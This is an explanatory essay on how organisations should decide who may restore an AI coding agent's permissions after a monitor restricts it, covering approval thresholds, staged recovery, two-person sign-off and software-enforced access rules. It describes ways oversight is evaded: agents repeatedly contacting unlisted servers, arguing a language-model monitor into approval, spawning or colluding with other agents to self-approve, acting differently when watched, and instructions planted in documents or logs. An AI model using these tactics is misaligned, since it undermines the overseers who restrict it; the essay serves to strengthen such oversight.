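Suppose the software company has four approval levels and limits the loss that approvers at each level may accept. The monitor cut the agent's access, so there is no minimum approval level. The shift lead works in operations and has no stake in the product team's results. The table is an illustration, not an industry standard, and its dollar limits are invented.

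| Level and the loss it may accept | Proven false alarm | Real but understood fault | Repeated attempt with no known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift lead: up to $100,000 | Restores full permissions | Keeps the agent on read-only access and sends the request up | Keeps the agent isolated and sends the request up |
| Head of an independent safety team: up to $5 million | Checks a sample of these decisions each month | Approves write access, with a person reviewing each change | Approves tests in a sealed environment |
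| Executive with the head of safety: up to $50 million | No role | Approve network access, including one new package site | Approve write access with review, but no network access |
| Board committee or outside body: more than $50 million, or serious harm to outsiders | No role | No role | Approves any network access |

In the false alarm, an engineer outside the product team has shown that the monitor misread an address that was already on the permitted list. The agent did nothing wrong, so lifting the restriction adds almost no risk, and the shift lead can do it right away.

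In the second case, a wrong setting sent the agent to an unlisted site for a package it needed. Engineers have corrected the setting, and the product team wants to add the site to the list. If write access with human review went wrong, repairs might cost $500,000, but the company could undo the changes, so the head of the safety team can approve it. A connection to the new site might leak code worth $5 million. That amount is within the safety head's limit, but a leak can't be undone, so the decision goes to someone one level higher.

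In the third case, the agent has tried to reach an unlisted server twice and nobody knows why. The unknown cause raises the required approval by one level, so the same write access now needs an executive and the head of safety. For network access, the company can no longer assume that restricting the agent to one package site would cap the loss at $5 million, since the agent may be looking for a way around such limits. Any connection therefore counts as a possible $50 million loss, and one level above that is the board committee or an outside body.

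How senior the approver should be depends on the permission being restored as well as on the incident. If a company named one approver per incident, either the board would have to approve even a sealed test, or the head of safety could restore network access.

A training run that could seriously harm people outside the company already requires the most senior approver, so an unknown cause can't raise the requirement any further. The company can then only ask for better evidence or keep the run paused.

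### Returning in stages

The recovery path in ARC-2, the November 2026 draft by Eide and Holt on governing robots, breaks the return into stages:

- **Shadow mode:** the system plans its actions, but a person must confirm anything consequential before it happens.
- **Supervised trial:** the system works under full human oversight for a set period and on a set list of tasks.
- **Audit-gated restoration:** before the system regains its authority, auditors examine the record of its behaviour, analysts identify the root cause of the trigger, and someone confirms the repair.
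- **Revalidation:** a system whose authorisation the organisation has revoked, rather than suspended, must pass the full certification again under current conditions.

Although revalidation comes last on the list, a revoked system needs it before anyone considers reauthorising the system, whereas a suspended system might never need it.

In shadow mode, the coding agent could propose repairs for an engineer to accept or reject one at a time. In the trial, it might make the changes itself while an engineer watches and can stop it. Auditors would then examine why it had contacted the server and whether the repair addressed that reason. Each stage gives the agent more freedom than the one before, so each needs approval from someone senior enough for the loss that stage could cause.

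A short trial can miss rare attempts to reach an unlisted server. If the agent still makes such an attempt in one of every 200 tasks, it has about a 61% chance of completing a 100-task trial without one (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 600 tasks (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), or 15 nights at 40 repairs a night. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when people are watching, so the audit should look for the cause of the attempts as well as count the nights without any.

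Eide and Holt argue that rules that can only tighten authority encourage concealment, because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting the fault. They therefore want the rules for lifting a suspension to be as clearly specified as the rules for imposing one.

The argument is persuasive, and banks have seen something similar in lenders who hide a customer's troubles to keep the account. But Eide and Holt offer no data for it, and they say that nobody has validated their framework on real or simulated operations. Also, if a team is certain that restrictions will be lifted quickly, it may come to treat them as a minor inconvenience. Teams should know in advance what the stages are, but they should not be guaranteed to pass them.

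Other organisations have separated the restart from the return to normal. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order calls for a startup plan, where applicable, with graded operations, testing after the restart, and any extra restrictions and oversight. The Federal Reserve (2026) also lifted its restrictions on Wells Fargo in steps. It ended the rest of its 2018 enforcement action in March 2026, nine months after lifting the growth cap and following a second outside review.

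### Ways round a threshold

A team that wants to avoid the board committee can try to make its request look smaller. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in which someone can manipulate an agent into reaching an approval gate through a series of harmless-looking steps that together break the rules. It also notes that the path to the gate may already contain a violation by the time a person sees the request. An approver who looks only at the latest step would miss both the combined effect of the steps and any earlier violation.

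The remedy is for the approver to count the steps together by assessing everything the agent could do after the latest one. Adding up their separate losses isn't enough. Suppose the product team asks on Monday for the agent to read customer records and on Thursday for a network connection. The agent can't send the records anywhere without the connection, and the connection exposes little without the records. Either request alone might fall within the shift lead's limit, but together they create a way to leak every customer's data.

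A team can also end a restriction by redefining its trigger. Such a change needs the same approval as lifting the restriction, a lesson from JPMorgan, where a new risk model made a limit breach disappear. Eide and Holt say the organisation should document how it sets its thresholds, when it may revise them, and what evidence a revision requires. The approver can then check a proposed change against that record.

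The easiest way to avoid senior approval may be to redefine the incident. Under the table above, calling an unexplained connection a "false alarm" moves the decision from the board committee to the shift lead, without any change to the monitor or its threshold. The company should therefore treat the cause as unknown until someone outside the product team has positive proof of an error. Failing to find anything wrong does not count as proof. The safety head reviews a monthly sample partly to check whether shift leads are treating it as proof.

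Some restrictions end because nobody renews them. An engineer who cuts the agent's access "for 72 hours" may intend the company to review the case by then, but the software will restore access at the deadline even if nobody has. A restriction should have a review date and stay in force until somebody decides to lift it. Under Zabolotnii's rules, if a required review misses its deadline, the system defers or stops and never approves itself.

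Approvals should expire automatically. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to one exact action and gives it an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it for another action. The company could similarly give the agent its network access for two weeks and require a fresh decision to extend it. If restrictions have review dates but no automatic expiry, people may forget harmless ones for months. If an approver misses a review date, her superior should hear about it the same day.

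The right approver may be asleep, which creates pressure to accept whoever is available, often a manager from the team that wants the agent back. The company should name deputies in advance who match the approver in independence as well as rank. Zabolotnii does not count a named role as oversight unless a qualified person can respond in time. For robots, Eide and Holt would specify the qualifications of the person who takes over, the longest acceptable wait, and what happens if nobody comes.

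If each of three people is reachable at night 80% of the time, at least one will be reachable about 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³), assuming their absences are independent. But having deputies also lets a team that is refused by one person try the next, so a refusal should bind all of them until there is new evidence.

### Do senior people know enough?

The main objection to seniority thresholds is that they take the decision away from the people who understand it. An engineer who has read the agent's logs knows more about the incident than the chief executive, and she probably feels less pressure from customers and investors. The night before Challenger flew, Thiokol's senior executives overruled its engineers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for ordinary restarts called for a shift supervisor licensed for the plant, not the head of the power company.

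The objection is right about knowledge and partly right about pressure. Junior staff feel commercial pressure too, often from the manager who writes their appraisals, and they have less power to resist it. Senior people have the authority, which the engineer lacks, to accept a large loss on the company's behalf and to tell the product team to wait. A threshold also forces information upwards. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Mulloy's waivers never reached the senior officials who approved the launch. If the waivers had needed their signatures, those officials would at least have known about the problem.

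A better answer is to split the decision between two people with different jobs. An independent expert signs off on the technical evidence, and an accountable executive accepts the remaining risk. They answer different questions, unlike two engineers entering the same command. The company can lift the restriction only if both sign.

For the coding agent, the expert might write that the agent contacted the server because of a wrong setting, that engineers have corrected it, that the monitor cut access within a second in 50 tests, and that nobody has tested the agent with the new package site. The executive would then write that she accepts a possible loss of $5 million and explain why the repairs are worth it. She may not edit the expert's statement, and the expert shouldn't soften it even if the product team is late.

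NASA similarly divides authority between a programme's management and a technical authority. Under its *Technical Authority FAQs*, requests to waive an engineering requirement go to the appropriate level of the technical authority, on the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Under this rule, a manager in Mulloy's position could not have waived his own constraint six times.

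In the Department of Defense, the responsible official may accept a serious or high risk only after the representative of the system's users concurs. That representative may know less engineering than an independent expert but speaks for people much closer to the danger. An AI company whose agent handles customer data could require a customer representative's concurrence in addition to the expert's and the executive's.

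The two-key design does not guarantee the expert's independence. Both people still work for the company, and the executive may control the expert's budget or choose her successor. If she repeatedly refuses requests, the company may send the next one to someone more willing to approve it. The board could reduce this risk by appointing the expert and requiring its consent to remove her, but most experts would still feel some pressure because the company pays them.

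The two approvers may also rely on each other, as any pair might. And if nobody understands why a model tries to escape, requiring an expert's signature won't explain it. The expert can honestly certify only what she tested and what happened. If the model repeats the attempt and nobody can explain why, the correct result may be that she cannot sign.

If the expert and the approver disagree, the restriction should stay while the case goes to someone more senior. The expert's written objection should go with the case unedited. This may be slow, and sometimes the delay will itself be dangerous.

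### When the restricted system protects something

A day's delay matters little for an agent that repairs failing tests, but much more for one that installs security patches, blocks fraudulent payments or watches other agents for signs of trouble. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be costly or impractical in a high-stakes setting where doing so would cause significant economic loss. Eide and Holt point out that withdrawing a robot's authority while it is moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair may cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent.

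Suppose the restricted agent installs patches, and each day without it brings a 1% chance of a $50 million break-in, an expected cost of about $500,000 a day. If an executive and the head of safety can decide in one day but the board committee takes five, waiting for the committee costs an extra $2 million. If wrongly restoring the agent would also cost $50 million, the committee is worth the wait only if it reduces the chance of that mistake by at least four percentage points (2 ÷ 50). For an agent whose absence costs $20,000 a day, the extra wait costs $80,000, and a reduction of 0.16 percentage points would be enough.

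Some protective systems may still need a senior approver. An agent that installs patches can usually change almost every machine in the company, so restoring its access by mistake could cost far more than $50 million. If a mistake would cost $200 million, the committee would need to reduce the chance of one by only one percentage point to justify the delay. Delays and mistakes are often both expensive with protective systems, and lowering the seniority threshold shortens delays but makes mistakes more likely.

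It is usually better to shorten the wait for a senior approver than to accept a more junior one. A board committee can agree in advance to meet by telephone within three hours for a short list of systems. In the meantime, the company can have people or an older tool install the urgent patches. It can also restore only the protective function, for example by letting the agent prepare patches that an engineer installs. Similarly, in Eide and Holt's fallback mode, the robot keeps only enough authority to set the patient down safely before it hands over to a person or stops.

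The company should write the list of protective systems before an incident. Otherwise, after an alarm, every product team will claim that its agent was protecting something. Systems on the list should get a faster decision, but the approver should need the same evidence and be just as independent.

The approver also needs to check that the protective work has resumed. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested CrewAI, a framework for building agents, in workflows that paused for approval where parallel tasks joined or the next branch was selected. The software recorded all 672 approvals but never carried out 336 of the approved actions. It blocked every action that the reviewer had rejected. The tests reused 42 original requests, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. After the scheduling code was repaired, the software carried out all 672 approved actions.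 But a company whose software still had the fault could approve the return of its patching agent, see the approval in the log, and remain unprotected.

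## How can software enforce the separation, and can an AI hold either role?

People can ignore a written rule about who may lift a restriction when the product team is waiting at 06:00. The software company can instead build the rule into the program that changes the coding agent's permissions, so that an invalid approval has no effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the action, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops it.

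### The access rule

A request to lift a restriction is valid only if the approver is not the imposer, the requester or the restricted system, holds the required level of seniority, and has approved one exact configuration for a limited time. Let *a* be the approver, *i* the imposer, *r* the requester and *s* the restricted system. Let *c* be the configuration about to take effect and *c*₀ the one the approver read. The request is valid when

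*a* ∉ {*i*, *r*, *s*}, level(*a*) ≥ level required for *c*, *c* = *c*₀, and the approval is unused and has not expired.

Every condition must hold, so a very senior approver can't make up for an expired approval.

Suppose a wrong setting sent the coding agent to an unlisted server, and engineers have corrected it. At 06:00 an engineer on the product team asks for write access with a person reviewing each change, and no network access. The head of the safety team approves this for 14 days. The permission software then works through the request:

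1. It looks up the restriction in its own records and finds that the monitor imposed it at 02:00. It ignores what the request says about this, because the product team wrote the request.
2. It compares the head of safety with the monitor, the engineer and the agent. She is none of them. It has to identify the person behind each account, or the engineer could approve his own request from a second login.
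3. It looks up the level this configuration needs and finds her rank in the company directory. If the team had also asked for a package site, her approval alone would fail here, because a possible leak needs an executive's consent too.
4. It confirms that the approval is still in date and that nobody has used it before.
5. Immediately before changing the permissions, it compares the configuration with the one she read.
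6. It makes the change, records it, and sets the new access to end after 14 days.

The comparison in step 5 comes late because somebody could alter the configuration after she signs. Software usually makes the comparison with a hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

The configuration should include more than the agent's permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties a test result to the version of the thing tested, the version of the checker and the environment in which the check ran. If the company tied its approvals to the same details, loosening the monitor's threshold would cancel an approval, just as changing the agent's model or instructions would. JPMorgan's traders got back under their limit through a similar change to how their risk was measured.

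Software can't check everything an approval depends on. It can compare names and ranks, but it can't detect whether the approver owes the product team a favour, so a person has to decide in advance who is eligible to approve. A hash of the approved configuration covers only what the company holds. If the configuration includes an outside package site, the site's owner can change the packages it serves the next day without changing the hash.

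### Dual authorisation and safe mode

NIST's catalogue contains two controls that cover parts of this rule. Under AC-3(2), dual authorisation, an organisation lists its sensitive commands, and its systems block them until two authorised people approve. NIST's stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. The company could put "restore the coding agent" on the list, but AC-3(2) would still allow the two approvals to come from the engineer who cut the access and the product manager who wants it back, both of whom the access rule excludes.

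A related control for changes to system components, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, adds that both people must have the skills to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and that both are accountable for it. That would rule out a second signature from somebody who can't read the configuration. But the control covers only whether engineers made the approved change correctly, and an approver also has to judge whether the change is a good idea.

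Tenable's *AC 3(2)* reproduces an older version of the NIST control, under which organisations do not require two approvals when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. That exemption seems to suit the cut at 02:00 better than NIST's current, weaker warning about delay.

*CP-12 Safe Mode* requires a system to enter a restricted mode when it detects certain conditions, with both the conditions and the restrictions defined by the organisation. A person or a program can activate safe mode, and NIST's examples include space operations, nuclear plants and air traffic control. The monitor's cut at 02:00 would fit this description well. The requirement covers entering safe mode but not who may end it. The company can fill that gap by putting "leave safe mode" on its AC-3(2) list and adding the access rule's exclusions.

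The Aerospace Corporation's *SV-AV-6* calls for a spacecraft to be able to restart in safe mode from a protected "gold" copy of its software, after checking that the copy hasn't been altered. A company could likewise run a restricted agent from a stored copy that the agent can't edit, in case someone has tampered with the agent's settings. This wouldn't help if the model itself caused the problem, because the stored copy contains the same model.

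### Designs that block self-approval

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of company documents for AI agents to consult. In its governed mode, each new document starts as a draft that agents can't use. A reviewer other than the author must publish it, even if the author has reviewer rights. The interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so a faulty app can't skip it.

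ContextNest governs documents, not agents' permissions, but the company could adapt the approval rule by replacing "author" with "imposer or requester". It would need to protect the setting that turns the rule on. The rule is off by default, so new documents go live immediately. One line of configuration turns it on, and a similarly small edit could presumably turn it off. Sulpovar and colleagues tested whether agents received the current version of a document and whether repeated searches gave the same results. They report no test of the approval rule and leave defences against someone impersonating a reviewer to future work.

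*L3M* cancels a file's approval when the file is edited, using hashes to carry out step 5 of the access rule. A human approves a build script with a command that agents can't use. The system then hashes the script, the files it includes by name and the scripts it calls, and stores the hash where no agent can write. The agent also can't supply extra instructions at run time, because these might make an approved script do something the human never considered.

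L3M's developers, at Amazon, have mathematically proved that some of the individual checks work, including one that prevents an agent from granting itself permissions. They argue, but haven't proved, that the checks also work together. The proofs assume that nobody has given the agent unrestricted access to the computer.

In a test on 37 tasks, an agent limited to actions that the system could undo, or that a human had bounded in advance, solved 27% within three attempts. With a shell, which let it run general commands, it solved about 42%. A restricted agent may therefore still do a good part of its work, which should make the product team less eager to have the restriction lifted.

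In Weber and Taneja's design, only promotions, which increase a script's autonomy, need human consent. The system reduces autonomy automatically if a safeguard fires or the script's behaviour drifts. A human considering a promotion sees a readable account of what it would change. The slower reasoning process stays in daily use, so it can take the work back at once. The system tests this fallback before any promotion and blocks the promotion if the fallback doesn't run. Their experiments test how consistently, cheaply and accurately the scripts work, but the permission rule is still a proposal.

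### An experiment with four separate roles

Jing tested a design that enforces the separation by putting four roles between an AI agent and the computer's operating system. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate allows each one, refuses it, or refers it to a human. If the human doesn't answer in time, the system refuses the action. An executor runs only the actions the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the records.

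The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 disguised ones, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them against eight versions of the system. Five of the disguised actions could not have run on the computer, so he left them out of the success rates.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
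|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced the last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, by limiting what the agent's programs can do to the computer, regardless of the gate's decision. With separate roles but no sandbox, nearly a third of the disguised attacks would have succeeded. The earlier steps changed several features at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much separating the roles helped.

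The sandbox also caused the loss of usefulness. It refused six ordinary tasks that the gate would have allowed, because the two had different lists of where the agent could write. At that rate, the sandbox would block four or five repairs a night for an agent attempting 40. Making the lists match should reduce the loss, but a company might then have to permit more than it wanted.

Jing's results on approvals matter most for lifting restrictions. His first version tied an approval to the description of an action instead of the exact file that would run. He changed the file after approval in seven live tests, and a decoy file was deleted in two of them. After he tied approvals to the file's contents, none of the seven changed files ran. With the same kind of check, the system blocked 90.3% of approval misuse in the benchmark, up from 61.3%. He also found that an agent could use some approvals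 twice, so he made each one valid for a single use.

He found these flaws and two others by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them all. One flaw made the system refuse legitimate requests, so it looked safer than it was. Another caused the log to lose records when several programs wrote to it at once, about 10% of records with two programs and 31% with eight. For the coding agent, the lost record might be the one showing who imposed the restriction. The company should therefore test its access rule by attacking it, using a harmless decoy agent and approvals that are expired, altered or signed by the requester.

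This is one independent researcher's work on one Windows computer. The 7.7% figure comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five succeeded (7.6%), but none was among the five the model predicted, so the close match between the two rates is little evidence that the model is accurate. His main figures also count every referral to a human as approved, so a careful human would probably do better. He did not test what happens when the agent tries to persuade the human or when several agents work together.

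### Why a monitor may restrict but not restore

It is reasonable to let an automated monitor impose restrictions. It can cut the coding agent's access within seconds, and even OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its research teams is slow by comparison. If the monitor is wrong, the company usually loses only a few hours of repairs.

Neither advantage applies to restoring access, because an hour's wait does little harm and a leak is permanent. The monitor would also judge the agent on the same signals as before, so it would usually repeat any mistake.

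If the monitor is a language model, the agent may also be able to change the monitor's verdict. In L3M's tests, a second model reviewed the agent's shell commands, and the agent could defend a command the reviewer objected to. The reviewer initially accepted about two-thirds of the commands. When it objected and the exchange went to a second round, it accepted the command about nine times in ten. The results don't show which commands were dangerous, so most of the objections may have been false alarms. But the figure is still a good reason not to let a restricted agent argue with the monitor that restricted it.

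### Can an AI be the approver?

A separate AI approver would be available at 06:00, could read every line of the logs, and wouldn't become less careful from fatigue after 50 requests. Its main weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the system it is judging. Models from one family often share training data and methods, so if one accepts a false explanation, the other may too, much as two human checkers with the same training can miss the same fault.

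In the L3M tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed the work of Claude Opus 5. If no smaller model were available, the agent's own model would do the reviewing. L3M sends a command to a human to decide only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree at the end, which happened for 2.4% of reviewed commands. This saves a lot of human time, but if both models wrongly classify a command as safe, no human sees it.

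Using a different company's model may not be enough. Jing had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra judge 59 disguised attacks after telling them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude let through 53, DeepSeek 56 and GPT-6 Astra all 59. Even if Claude and DeepSeek had refused entirely different attacks, the three models together would have stopped only nine. Jing counted a request for human confirmation as letting the attack through, so a company that treated such requests as refusals would get better results.

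The models were also inconsistent. Depending on the model, five runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time. A product team that can ask more than once could therefore get a wrong approval by repeating its request. An AI that wrongly approves a request 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of approving it at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). A refusal from an AI approver must therefore stand until there is new evidence.

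Agents can also approve one another's requests. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, separation of duties works for people because they can't approve their own requests, but agents can do so by passing requests through each other. Suppose the coding agent creates a second agent, which approves the first one's return. A simple version of the access rule accepts the approval because the two agents have different names, even though one party is behind both. The same problem arises when two agents routinely clear each other's restrictions, even if neither created the other.

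L3M has a partial remedy. An agent can't give the agents it creates more authority than it has, so one without the right to approve can't create an approver. By default, agents with the same parent also can't send each other messages. The software company could go further and treat all agents that one team runs, or that use the same model, as a single party under the access rule. This would exclude some good reviewers, but an agent's name is too easy to change for the rule to depend on it.

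*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that AI agents only suggest actions, while a fixed-rule program decides under signed policies. Such a program always gives the same answer to the same input, and arguments can't change its decision. It can apply most of the access rule, because it can check records to see whether the approver is also the requester. But it can't judge whether a repair will stop the agent from trying again.

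For now, if an AI refuses a request, the request could reasonably go to a more senior person, but the AI's approval alone shouldn't be enough to restore anything that could cause permanent harm. An AI also can't accept a $5 million risk on the company's behalf, so a person would still have to.

### When an AI writes the evidence

A human approver may depend on AI even if no AI has a vote. The coding agent's logs for one night could run to thousands of lines, so the head of safety will probably read a summary written by a model. If the model left out the second attempt to reach the server, she would make her decision without knowing about it.

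Showing the approver only the requested action can hide a problem in the earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the user could easily approve. A complete history would contain the problem but leave the user to find it. The paper proposes showing the request alongside the earlier steps that bear on it.

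Someone or something still has to choose those steps, and it shouldn't be the restricted agent. Under the AAM/5C proposal, components other than the agent being judged must confirm the facts behind a decision. For the coding agent, the code store could supply the list of edits alongside the firewall's connection records. A model could then help the approver search these records, linking each claim it makes to the original entry so that she can check the important ones.

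A model that reads the agent's logs may also encounter instructions planted in them. L3M's developers describe a way to limit the damage. A program gives the suspect text to a fresh model that has no permissions, asks it one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The text can therefore influence only which of the three words comes back, which is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The answer can still be wrong, so if the question is "Did the agent try again?", the approver shouldn't treat "no" as proof that it didn't.

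Sometimes the records are incomplete too. Outside evaluators found a monitoring weakness at OpenAI that could have led an approver to miss hundreds of an agent's actions, even after carefully reading every available record. If the case for lifting a restriction depends on records that the restricted system could have influenced, the approver should ask for a test whose result somebody else can observe, and keep the restriction in place until she has the result.
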